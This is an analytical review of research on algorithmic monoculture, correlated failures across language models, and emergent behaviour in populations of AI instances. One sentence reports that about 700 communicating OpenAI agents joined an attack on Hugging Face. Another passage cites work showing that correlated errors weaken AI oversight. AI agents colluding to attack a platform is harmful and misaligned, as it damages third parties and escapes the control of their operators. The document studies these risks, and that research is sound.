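Creel and Hellman's *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) is the best-known statement of the worry that monoculture will shut some people out of work altogether. As Hedden and Raghavan describe the argument in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), someone rejected by one firm's algorithm can normally try another firm, which may judge them differently. If every firm uses the same algorithm, applying elsewhere no longer gives them a real second chance. Hedden and Raghavan also report that Creel and Hellman propose making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending.

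Creel has since based the objection on contractualism, the moral theory that a rule is wrong if someone could reasonably reject it. On her view, people whom every employer screens out could reasonably reject monoculture if an alternative that is easy to adopt would reduce the number of people in their position, rather than just exclude others instead.

Hedden and Raghavan (Raghavan also co-wrote the hiring theorem) reply that monoculture doesn't change the number of people without jobs. With 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left out however the firms choose. A firm that doesn't get its first choice hires the next person on the list, so another firm may still hire a candidate whom one firm rejects. Using different algorithms can also exclude strong candidates. If each firm hires one person and the firms' first choices are all different, someone every algorithm ranks second doesn't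 get a job.

They consider several ways to rescue the objection:

- *Monoculture might exclude a whole social group.* It will if the one algorithm ranks everyone in that group at the bottom, and several different algorithms would then be safer. But if no algorithm has such an extreme bias, several algorithms can still exclude the whole group between them, while a single one can't.
- *Monoculture might give some people no chance at all.* Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires giving everyone a chance when some candidates are better qualified. Even if it does, they argue, an all-or-nothing outcome can be closer to the ideal. If two people ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the first person the job is closer to that than tossing a coin.
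- *The same people might be out of work every year.* A good algorithm would respond to new qualifications and experience, and a set of different algorithms could also keep excluding the same people.

They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when it comes from one algorithm than when it results from many algorithms and the order in which firms hire.

The argument about numbers is convincing when the number of places is fixed and each person can take only one. It does not apply to harms such as dangerous medical advice, because good answers are not in fixed supply. If someone asks three health apps whether to stop taking a drug and all three run the same faulty model, they may get the same dangerous answer three times, and nobody else gets a better answer as a result. If one of the apps had used a different model, they might have been given a warning. Hedden and Raghavan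 leave medicine and criminal justice to future work because those fields are structured differently from hiring.

The argument also settles less about hiring than it seems to, because we can't tell from the number of people without jobs how often one fault counts against the same applicant everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan mention Kyle Behm, who was rejected repeatedly and then learned that all the firms were using the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Somebody else presumably got each job, so his rejections didn't raise unemployment.

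Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated how far using different models would reduce the share of applicants who get no interviews. Language models rated real CVs against job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. The figure would have been 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random, and 75% if all 20 had used the same ranking.

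Diversity therefore gave many more people an interview, though far fewer than independent choices would have. We shouldn't treat all of the 20% as errors, because some applicants may have been unsuitable, and good models ought to agree about them. Hedden and Raghavan would also object that extra interviews don't create extra jobs.

### Randomising decisions and combining models

Creel's preferred remedy is for individual firms to randomise some of their screening decisions. Suppose three employers use the same model to screen a thousand qualified people, and each rejects the hundred with the lowest scores. All three then reject the same hundred people. If each employer instead tossed a coin to decide whether to reject each of the 200 lowest scorers, it would still reject about a hundred, but only about 25 people would be rejected by all three.

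Randomisation makes sense if the scores near the bottom contain little information, or if a third rejection harms a person more than a first. If the scores are informative, randomising will lead the employers to hire worse candidates. It is also a poor remedy for dangerous advice, which the developer should correct instead.

A developer could also introduce randomness earlier, by training several models. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask when several models trained on a single dataset can avoid all failing on the same person. Retraining with new random choices can help if a failure depends on those choices, but a gap in the data is likely to leave the same gap in every new model.

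Suppose one applicant in a thousand has an unusual but valid qualification. A training set of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody with that qualification, in which case every model trained on it may reject such people. With 7,000 people, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues proved that collecting more data is unavoidable in the worst case. Raising a deployed chatbot's temperature to make its answers more varied is a much weaker remedy than retraining. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work on code in which changing the temperature and prompts failed to restore the variety the model had lost.

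Hedden and Raghavan favour combining several algorithms into one, known as an *ensemble*. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that all used the average of many independent estimates hired the best people. Firms that each used their own estimate did almost as well, and firms that all used a single estimate did worse. An ensemble can only average out errors that differ, so an ensemble of copies would reduce the randomness in a model's answers but not the errors that every copy makes. Hedden and Raghavan accept that collecting many independent estimates may be too expensive in practice.

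The objection to monoculture that Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that it may stop people learning. If the first few customers at a good restaurant have a bad meal, a recommendation system used by everyone may stop suggesting it, and nobody will find out that the first impression was wrong. With several separate systems, it is more likely that at least one will keep suggesting the restaurant. They proved for a simple model with two options that, over a long enough period, a single system is more likely than several separate ones to misidentify the better option. Large platforms reduce the problem by deliberately showing some less promising results, and in hiring, most firms have to try lower-ranked people anyway.

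### Does changing supplier make failures independent?

A deployer that wants a second opinion might buy one from another company. Recent studies suggest that such an opinion is often much less independent than one would expect from a different brand, although the results vary widely.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models to judge which of two responses was better and compared the models' mistakes. Their main panel of ten judges used five small models with two prompts each. They also tested three of the most capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. The last column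 below gives the effective number calculated from each average correlation.

| Models | Source | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from five small models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Claude and Gemini | *Response drift across frontier large language models* | 0.12 | 1.8 |
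| Eight other models | *Response drift across frontier large language models* | 0.90 | 1.1 |

Claude's and Gemini's errors were almost independent in one study but had a correlation of 0.74 in the forecasting study. The tasks, scoring and possibly the model versions differed, so neither figure is a fixed property of the two companies' models. A hospital choosing a second model to check drug doses would have to measure how often the two models fail together on that task.

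Human forecasters' errors are also correlated, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. Three people would still usually provide more independent information than those three models did.

Part of the correlation could arise because some questions are hard for every model. Hossain and colleagues tested this by adjusting for how difficult each item was for the small models, and the correlation among the most capable models barely changed on their main dataset. Whether the judges came from the same company also made little difference on that dataset. The average correlation was 0.42 between capable models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

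Kim and colleagues compared more models, 71 on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Using models from different companies therefore seems to help, but it removes only a small part of the agreement.

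In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, even after subtracting the agreement that chance would produce at each model's accuracy. This correction is needed because accurate models often agree simply by being right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be correct on 81% of questions.

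The reason is unclear. The models may have learned from much of the same text or gone through similar training, but Hossain and colleagues found that one common type of fine-tuning did not raise the correlation among small models. Similar data can matter in simpler systems. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Sarna and Lin, who work for insurers, built eight models of house prices that each left out a different piece of information. They found that the errors of all eight were still moderately to strongly correlated, and they warn that hospitals could build separate dosing systems from the same public data and all prescribe wrong doses at the same time.

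Looking at a model's behaviour may be a better way to choose a second model. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how much the writing of 38 models differed by testing how well a file-compression program could compress two models' responses together. They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. After adjustment for chance, shared failure was about half as high among the most different pairs as among the most similar (0.086 compared with 0.167). The link was fairly weak for individual pairs, so the method could help a deployer draw up a shortlist but could not replace a direct test.

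*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which using an auditor from a different model family did not reduce shared errors. The combination whose errors overlapped least with those of the judge it replaced gained the most, 10 percentage points, while the combination with the most overlap gained 3.

Greater independence among judges does not always improve the final decision. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six capable ones, which raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% achieved by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. The small models made different mistakes from the capable ones, but they also made many more.

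Rewording the prompt seems to do very little to keep copies of one model from failing together, though it takes less effort than finding a second model. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that programs written by one model tended to fail on the same inputs and that changing the prompt had a negligible effect. Changing the model had the largest effect, but programs written by different models still often failed together, especially on unusual inputs.

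## Testing whether the harm arises from interaction

Copies of one model can fail at the same time without affecting one another. If a bad update makes a thousand instances recommend the same wrong dose, each would have recommended it even with the other 999 switched off. An investigator therefore needs to find out whether any of the harm depends on the instances interacting. This affects the remedy, because retraining the model can remove a shared fault, but harm from interaction may continue even when every instance behaves well on its own.

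A property of a whole is *weakly emergent* if someone could derive it from the parts and their circumstances, but only by following the interactions step by step. It is *strongly emergent* if nobody could derive it from the parts even in principle.

Claims about AI populations need only weak emergence. An instance computes each reply from its weights, its input and some random numbers. Someone who had all of these for every instance, and knew when each message arrived, could replay the episode and watch the harm develop. Real records are rarely complete, and nobody can replay the human users, but gaps in the evidence don't make a harm strongly emergent. A developer can in principle discover a weakly emergent harm before release by simulating a population, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

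### When a whole is only the sum of its parts

In *Aggregativity*, first published in 1997, Wimsatt (2022) analyses emergence as the failure of a whole to be "nothing more than the sum of its parts". A property is a mere aggregate only if it meets four conditions. The table applies these conditions to the number of dangerous replies in private chats, and to the delay when a navigation assistant sends thousands of drivers down the same side road.

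| Condition | Dangerous replies | Delay on the side road |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping similar parts changes nothing | Holds | Holds |
| The property scales with the number of parts | Holds, since twice as many chats give twice as many cases | Fails, since 50 cars cause no delay and 5,000 cause a jam |
| Splitting the whole and reassembling it changes nothing | Holds, since regional totals add up to the national one | Fails, since the delays of ten groups driving on ten different days don't add up to the delay of all 5,000 at once |
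| Parts neither help nor hinder one another | Holds | Fails, since each car slows those behind it |

Copies of one model easily meet the swapping condition, because two new instances with the same weights and instructions are interchangeable, at least until they acquire different memories or roles. But an investigator can learn very little from this about whether the harm arises from interaction, since interchangeable parts can still cause harm by interacting, as identical cars can cause a traffic jam.

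Group size can affect performance even when groups are small. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, ran 7,150 groups of 3 to 15 GPT-4.1 instances on a guessing game that requires teamwork. Each extra member cut the odds of success by about 8%. At that rate, the odds for a group of 15 are little more than a third of those for a group of three. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a model can rank highly on standard tests and still produce strategies that destabilise cooperation when many agents interact.

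For the splitting condition, suppose 24 instances work in three groups of eight, and each group settles on a different name for a type of customer complaint. Every pair within a group uses the same name. If the company merges the groups, only 30% of all pairs use the same name, although no instance has changed.

An investigator usually needs an experiment to tell whether copies help or hinder one another. In Hammond and colleagues' chain of rewritten news articles, for example, each rewrite lost about five percentage points of accuracy on average. The researchers could compare this with the loss when separate instances each rewrite an original article once. If that loss is also about five points, the chain's total loss is close to the sum of what the instances would lose separately. If it is only one point, most of the damage comes from instances working on one another's output.

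The conditions can hold for one way of dividing a system and fail for another. If a couple breaks up because of the combined effect of two chats, one with each partner, totals for different cities will still add up, because most couples live in one city. But an investigator who studies users one at a time will separate the partners and miss the interaction. Wimsatt warned in a later paper that we are easily fooled into treating a property as an aggregate when we extrapolate from one division of a system to another.

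Correlation can also lead to interaction harm. If 11,000 people need hospital treatment on the same day because a chatbot gave them bad advice, some may die waiting for a bed who would have survived if the cases had arrived over eleven days. The shared fault caused the injuries, but the extra deaths occurred because the injured competed for beds.

### Populations of copies that agree on a name

The best-known experiment on populations of copies comes from Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They used the *naming game*, in which players meet in pairs and try to agree on a name. Each population normally had 24 instances of one model. In each encounter, two randomly selected instances each chose a letter from a list of ten, and each gained 100 points if the letters matched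 or lost 50 if they didn't. An instance could see its last five encounters, but its instructions didn't mention a wider population.

Two instances choosing at random would match 10% of the time. With each of the four models tested, the whole population came to use one letter, within 15 rounds for three of them. Populations of up to 200 instances also reached agreement. Any letter would have worked equally well, and the instructions offered no reward for agreement across the population.

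Some letters won much more often than others, even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, which had shown no significant preference among the ten letters on their first choice. Flint Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can emerge without individual bias.

They traced the bias in a simpler game with only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on its first turn, which is not significantly different from half. By the third turn it had a clear preference, which depended on its history:

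| History | Chance of choosing M next | Chance of choosing M if the letters in the history are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Chose Q and met M, then chose M and met Q | 54.9% | 84.8% |
| Chose Q and met M, then both chose M | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| Both chose Q, then chose Q and met M | 93.6% | 15.9% |
| Both chose M twice | 99.9% | 1.1% |

If the model treated the letters alike, the two figures in each row would add up to 100%, but those in the top row add up to almost 140%. The eight histories are about equally likely, and their average is 56.3%, the same as the overall figure Flint Ashery and colleagues report for the third turn. Instances then met M more often, so choosing M succeeded more often, and the preference grew.

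The individual instances were therefore neutral only when they had no memory. Their responses to certain histories were already biased, and the population's bias follows from those responses, which makes this a clear case of weak emergence. A safety test consisting of one question to each instance in a new chat would miss the bias, but a test that supplied the right histories could find it without running a population.

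*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses this shortcut, replacing live models in its simulations with tables that give the probability of each choice after each history. The tables come from four models, and the simulated populations behaved much like live ones, which would be surprising if the conventions were strongly emergent. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an AI agent given the same prompt behaves the same way in a measurement as in a population, an advantage over research on humans, who may behave differently in a laboratory.

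Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a minority could overturn a convention. They started with a population that had agreed on one letter and added instances that always chose the other. In populations of 48 copies of Llama 3, one such instance (2%) was enough to overturn a convention on the weaker letter. The largest threshold was 67%, a majority, for Llama 2. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any such instances. Experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%.

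A convention about letters is harmless, but an insurer's claims assistants could harm customers if they read one another's past decisions and settled on rejecting a certain type of valid claim. If the threshold for changing a convention were as low as 2%, one faulty or hacked instance in fifty could change how all of them treat customers.

### Interaction or a shared habit?

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer two criticisms that Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg made of the experiment. One is that the game makes agreement trivial, because players keep the last name that matched. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that this helps a pair agree but can hinder a population, because different pairs may start with different names.

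The other objection is that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced the known result. Flint Ashery and colleagues asked several models about the instructions, and every response described a game with one opponent. They also argue that a model following a memorised script would not have changed its answer when a minority kept choosing another letter. Both points make a memorised script for the whole population unlikely, though a model's description of a game is weak evidence of how it plays.

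A shared preference is a simpler explanation for agreement, and it seems to account for much of the results of a later experiment. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with 24 agents, ten names and twelve small open-weight models. Ten of the models formed conventions, six of them within 50 encounters, the earliest point at which the program could detect one. Detailed records survived for five of those six, and in all five, the agents matched on the name at the top of the list in each of the first twenty encounters.

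The agents could hardly have learned this from one another, since they agreed from the start. They had all seen the names in the same order, and the program substituted the top name whenever it could not read a reply. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent the list in its own random order. The same five models still agreed, but needed 75 to 129 encounters, far fewer than the 2,076 typical of the classical naming game, which uses simple simulated players instead of language models.

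The agents therefore shared a preference for certain names, which isolated copies would also have had. Interaction spread that preference through the population once the shared list order no longer produced agreement. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already randomised the order for each player, so list order can't explain their results. But when they let agents choose from the whole alphabet, populations always settled on A, which most individual agents had preferred from the start.

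The threshold for changing a convention also varied between models in Bin Tareaf's experiments. Two models changed convention with a committed minority of 20%, five needed 30% or more, and two did not change even at 40%. The models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so these thresholds may not apply to those in large commercial deployments. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) reports three distinct patterns of behaviour across three models, depending on model and temperature. An investigator should therefore test the same model at the same settings as the deployment that caused the harm.

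### Measuring coordination from records

Investigators who have records of a population but can't rerun it may be able to look for statistical signs of interaction. Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a system is emergent only if its parts carry *synergistic* information, meaning information about an outcome that the parts provide only in combination.

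Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a lamp lights if the results differ. Knowing one result tells you nothing about the lamp, but knowing both tells you whether it is lit. The information is entirely synergistic. Now suppose both people report the same coin toss, and the lamp lights on heads. Either report is enough, so the information is *redundant*. Information that only one part provides is *unique*. For two parts $X_1$ and $X_2$ and an outcome $Y$,

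$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\text{Redundant}+\text{Unique}_1+\text{Unique}_2+\text{Synergistic},$$

where $I$ measures, in bits, how much the parts together reveal about the outcome. Both examples have a total of one bit.

Riedl and Rosas conclude that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can provide only redundant information. Instances with the same weights can still provide synergistic information if their contexts or random choices lead them to behave differently.

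Riedl tested for synergy with groups of ten GPT-4.1 instances. Each instance proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The instances couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Ten identical guesses can't reach a target such as 103, because their total is always a multiple of ten, so the instances have to take different roles.

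There were 200 groups in each of three conditions. One had only the rules, another gave each instance a persona, and the last added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. One of Riedl's measures was

$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}),$$

where $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$ and $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess, adjusted for the target. A positive score means that the group's error predicts its next error better than the separate predictions from individual guesses do when added together. Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data, in which the guesses no longer belonged to the same agents or no longer lined up in time.

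Only about 3.5% of the groups had individually significant scores, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. When Riedl combined the evidence from all the groups, the result was highly significant ($p<10^{-16}$). This can happen if many groups show a slight effect that is too weak to detect in any one of them. The test is therefore much better at showing that a type of population tends to coordinate than at showing that one particular population did, which is what an investigator with records of a single incident would need to show.

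The instruction to think about others made the groups' behaviour more predictable, but it did not significantly change how often they succeeded. Three other models also showed strong evidence of synergy, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate. These results all come from one game, designed so that players need complementary roles.

The measure can also miss an important kind of interaction harm. Suppose a navigation assistant sends all 5,000 drivers down either the motorway or the side road, and the side road always jams when they all take it. Any one driver's route is then enough to predict whether there is a jam, so the information is entirely redundant. A search for synergy would find nothing, even though one car alone would not cause a jam. Riedl acknowledges that redundancy can push the score below zero even when synergy exists, and copies of one model are likely to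 be highly redundant.

### Loss of diversity

If a thousand people ask a chatbot for a metaphor about time and all get "time is a river", each has a usable metaphor, but the set of answers lacks variety, which is a property no single answer can have. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) cites Doshi and Hauser (2024) as an early example of research arguing that language models could reduce the diversity of what people collectively express.

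Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for this loss in the answers of more than 70 models. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and used another model to score how similar the answers were in meaning. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity was above 0.8 (the maximum is 1). Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

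These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, because answers to the same request share a subject and often a format. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers score only 0.1 to 0.2, but those answers mostly come from unrelated requests. They describe this range as a guide to the scale rather than a matched baseline.

For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction. Neither group measured how similar people's answers to the same requests are, so we don't know whether the models are less varied than human writers.

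The metaphor about time was a favourable example for the hivemind claim. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and found that 80.5% compared time to a river, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Changing the prompt also reliably increased the measured variety, so a deployer may be able to reduce the problem without waiting for the developer to retrain the model.

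The variety of answers fails Wimsatt's splitting condition. If everyone using one app gets the answer "river" and everyone using another gets "weaver", neither group's answers vary, but the combined set does. Yet the instances have not influenced one another, and the answers within each app match because the instances share tendencies. Failing one of the four conditions therefore does not show that instances interacted.

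If the sameness of chatbots' answers causes harm, it could still be interaction harm. One river metaphor does no damage, but people who see thousands of them and little else may stop thinking of alternatives. To establish that this happens, researchers would have to follow readers over time, because measurements of chatbots' answers show only what people might be exposed to.

### Comparing isolated and connected instances

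Large populations of communicating agents already exist outside these experiments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, running more than one model, had communicated with one another the previous month, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The most direct way to test for interaction is to run the same number of instances twice, once connected and once isolated. Both groups should have the same mix of models, instructions, tools, settings and outside information. The isolated instances receive no messages from one another and share no memory or files. The interaction harm is then

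$$H_{\text{connected}}-H_{\text{isolated}}.$$

The connected and isolated groups need the same number of instances because a thousand isolated instances will usually do more harm in total than one. If we compared one instance with a connected thousand, we would mistake the effect of having more instances for an effect of interaction. Both groups also need the same outside information because a false news story can mislead every instance whether or not they communicate.

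Connected instances also read more text, which could change their behaviour whatever its source. A third group can help to separate this effect. Its members receive messages that other instances wrote before having any contact, but their own replies go nowhere. Suppose an insurer tests 1,000 claims assistants in this way, with one valid claim each. These are hypothetical numbers of wrongful rejections under three different faults:

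| Fault | Isolated | One-way messages | Connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update gives every instance the wrong rule | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Instances copy mistakes from one another's notes | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Instances reinforce one another's doubts in discussion | 20 | 25 | 90 |

The faulty update causes the most rejections when the instances are isolated, and connecting them makes no difference, so none of its harm comes from interaction, even though the failures may be perfectly correlated. With the copied mistakes, reading the notes alone causes 40 extra rejections, so the insurer could check notes before sharing them. The discussions cause 70 extra rejections, only five of which come from one-way messages, so limiting how often instances reply to one another would probably help more than checking their initial messages.

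The insurer would need to repeat the test with many separate populations. A thousand connected instances can influence one another, so one run gives only one independent observation of how a population behaves. The insurer should compare the spread of the results as well as the average, because interaction might leave the average unchanged while making a few populations fail very badly.

If instances affect one another only through the outside world, blocking their messages won't isolate them. For the side road, an investigator could simulate each driver's journey without the other 4,999 and add up the delays. If each driver would have had no delay alone but loses 20 minutes when all 5,000 travel together, the interaction harm is 100,000 minutes.

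The choice of cases also affects whether a test detects the effects of interaction. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), agents judged whether to escalate or dismiss a series of incidents, both alone and in populations. When the evidence was clear, populations reached much the same judgments as isolated agents. Two borderline cases differed only in whether one unimportant record was missing or had arrived. Isolated agents judged them slightly differently, and this difference nearly disappeared when "dismiss" was listed first. Interaction made the difference between the two cases several times larger when agents couldn't see one another's reasons, but barely increased it when they could. An investigator who tested only clear cases would have concluded that interaction made almost no difference.

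## Whether the explanation can stop at individual instances

Suppose a thousand products advise people on what salary to ask for, and they often give women a lower figure than men with the same record. An investigator could explain this by describing the individual conversations, the model behind them, the people who built and deployed it, or one model's dominance of the market. All four explanations can be true at once, but they suggest different remedies.

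Philosophers and social scientists have argued for more than a century about whether explanations of social facts should end with individuals. By "individuals", both sides usually mean human beings, no two of whom are alike. Instances of one model aren't human and can be almost identical, so the arguments need some adjustment before they apply to them.

### Weber's motives and Watkins's "rock bottom"

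*Methodological individualism* is the view that we should explain social phenomena through the actions and attitudes of individuals. Its classic statement is in Max Weber's *Economy and Society* (1922). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, Weber started from individual action because we can understand the motives behind it. If someone coughs and then apologises, the cough is only behaviour, but we can grasp the motive for the apology. Weber thought that only individual people have motives, even though we may talk as if a state or a company had plans of its own, so an explanation has to reach individuals.

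The people involved need not have intended the result. Friedrich Hayek gave the example of a path through a wood. One person takes the easiest way through, which makes the same route slightly easier for the next person, and eventually there is a path that nobody planned. One AI model could end up in all thousand products in much the same way. If each deployer picks the model with the most ready-made tools, each choice gives programmers another reason to write tools for that model.

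J.W.N. Watkins put the view more strictly in the 1950s. *Methodological individualism reconsidered* (Lukes, 1968) quotes Watkins's distinction between "half-way" and "rock-bottom" explanations. A half-way explanation links one large-scale fact, such as inflation, to another, such as full employment. A rock-bottom explanation deduces the large-scale fact from statements about individuals' dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations with one another. Watkins allowed the individuals to remain anonymous, so the explanation could use typical dispositions.

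Watkins's scheme fits copies of an AI model better than it fits people, although neither he nor Weber wrote about such copies. It fits better because instances with the same weights share their dispositions, while a "typical disposition" in a human crowd is a rough average.

Weber's reason is harder to apply, because it isn't clear that an instance has motives. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that we can describe an AI system at several levels, and that describing its algorithm doesn't make it wrong to describe the system as an agent. We can also describe a human being as a physical system, but for many purposes we have to treat them as someone with intentions. If the same is true of an instance, we could explain its advice by its reasons, as Weber wanted.

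Even then, the reasons might not explain the bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses evidence that stepparents are far more likely than biological parents to kill very young children in their care. Almost everyone is sometimes angry with a child, so anger doesn't explain the difference. The cause may be an involuntary reaction that restrains biological parents slightly more often. Similarly, a model's goal may be to suggest a fair salary for both a man and a woman, while associations in its weights could lead to a lower figure for her. An investigator who read only the model's stated reasons would then find nothing wrong.

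### Social facts inside descriptions of individuals

Lukes objects that methodological individualists don't say clearly what counts as a fact about an individual. He distinguishes four types of description, ordered from least to most social. The last column of this table extends his list to AI.

| Type of description | Lukes's examples for people | Possible equivalents for an instance |
|---|---|---|
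| Physical | Genetic make-up, brain states | Weights, numerical activity inside the model |
| Psychological, with no social reference | Aggression, gratification | Tending to choose the first item in a list |
| Slightly social | Cooperation, power, esteem | Deferring to the user |
| Fully social | Cashing cheques, saluting, voting | Recommending a starting salary for a nurse |

Lukes argues that nobody has given a plausible reason to think that explanations using only the first two types could explain social life. The third type can yield useful explanations, but he sees no reason why every good explanation should be of that type. Allowing the fourth type makes methodological individualism harmless but pointless, he argues, because that type includes acts such as cashing a cheque, which require a bank. The social facts have only been "swept under the carpet", and he asks why we should have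 to talk about the bank teller but not the bank.

Describing a single instance raises the same difficulty. "It told a nurse to ask for too little" describes one conversation, but it presupposes hospitals, pay scales and some standard of fair pay. The model's weights can be listed without reference to any of these, but nobody could tell from the list alone that the advice was unfair.

Lukes also quotes Thomas Hobbes, who imagined people springing out of the earth "like mushrooms", fully grown and having had no dealings with one another. Though a poor description of people, this describes instances quite well, since each one starts fully formed. But the model they run learned from text and judgments that people produced in a particular society.

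Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, make a related criticism of AI research. They say it mostly studies individual agents, so it can reveal which values a model reproduces but not how those values formed. They would also examine the organisation's decisions, such as whom it hires to label training examples, what guidelines the labellers follow and how it settles disagreements. In the salary case, tests of the model could reveal the bias but miss its cause, which might be that labellers had rewarded "realistic" figures and judged realism by what women already earned.

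### What exists and what explains

Society obviously consists of people. *Ontological individualism* is the stronger claim that only individuals are real, or that social facts depend entirely on facts about them. Lukes separates both from methodological individualism, which is a claim about explanation. An army consists of soldiers, but we can call someone a soldier only because armies exist. Someone could accept that the thousand salary products consist only of people, instances and machines, yet deny that a list of conversations best explains what happened to women's pay.

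Émile Durkheim took the opposite extreme from Watkins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* quotes his rule that the cause of a social fact "should be sought among the social facts preceding it". Methodological holists can also take the weaker position that some explanations should refer to social facts while others can be individualist.

The philosopher Brian Epstein disputes the claim about what exists, arguing that social facts depend on more than people. For example, a flood could make a company insolvent by destroying its uninsured warehouse while its staff and creditors all slept, without any change in their attitudes or actions. Similarly, whether one model dominates a market depends partly on which files are on which servers, and an automatic update could change this overnight. Counting instances as individuals would let an individualist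 account include some of these non-human facts, but not those about servers, contracts or pay records.

A half-way explanation can also be enough for practical purposes. Violent crime fell sharply in the United States in the 1990s, and criminologists compared places with different policies and populations to find out why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if they had established that the cause was a fall in the number of young men, this would have been a real discovery even if nobody knew what any criminal had been thinking. Likewise, an investigator who finds that biased advice began with one model update can recommend restoring the earlier version before anyone understands what changed in the weights.

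### Explanations above the level of the individual

James Coleman, a sociologist, kept individuals in the explanation but put social conditions at both ends. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) uses his scheme, known as Coleman's boat, to study AI agents. Large-scale conditions influence what individuals do, and their actions combine into new large-scale conditions. Applied to the salary products, it has three steps:

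1. Women's lower average pay enters the model's training data and the details that users type in.
2. Instances suggest lower figures to women, who ask employers for less.
3. The requests help to keep women's average pay low.

Without the middle step, we would know that the pay gap persisted but not how the products contributed. We also need the other steps to explain why the figures were low.

Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, apply a similar scheme to populations of AI agents. They adopt a form of methodological individualism that looks for mechanisms, but say this doesn't require reducing everything to individual agents. The rules for who can see which messages, who acts first and what agents remember are causes too. To find out which rules matter, they propose changing one at a time and watching whether the collective pattern changes. They would also test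 whether making the population less uniform has an effect.

In one example, agents repeatedly browsed a feed of 48 news items, shown in a new random order each time, and decided which to endorse. They chose almost entirely from the first few items, and likes affected their choices only among those. Agents endorsed an item more often if it had some likes, but additional likes had no systematic effect.

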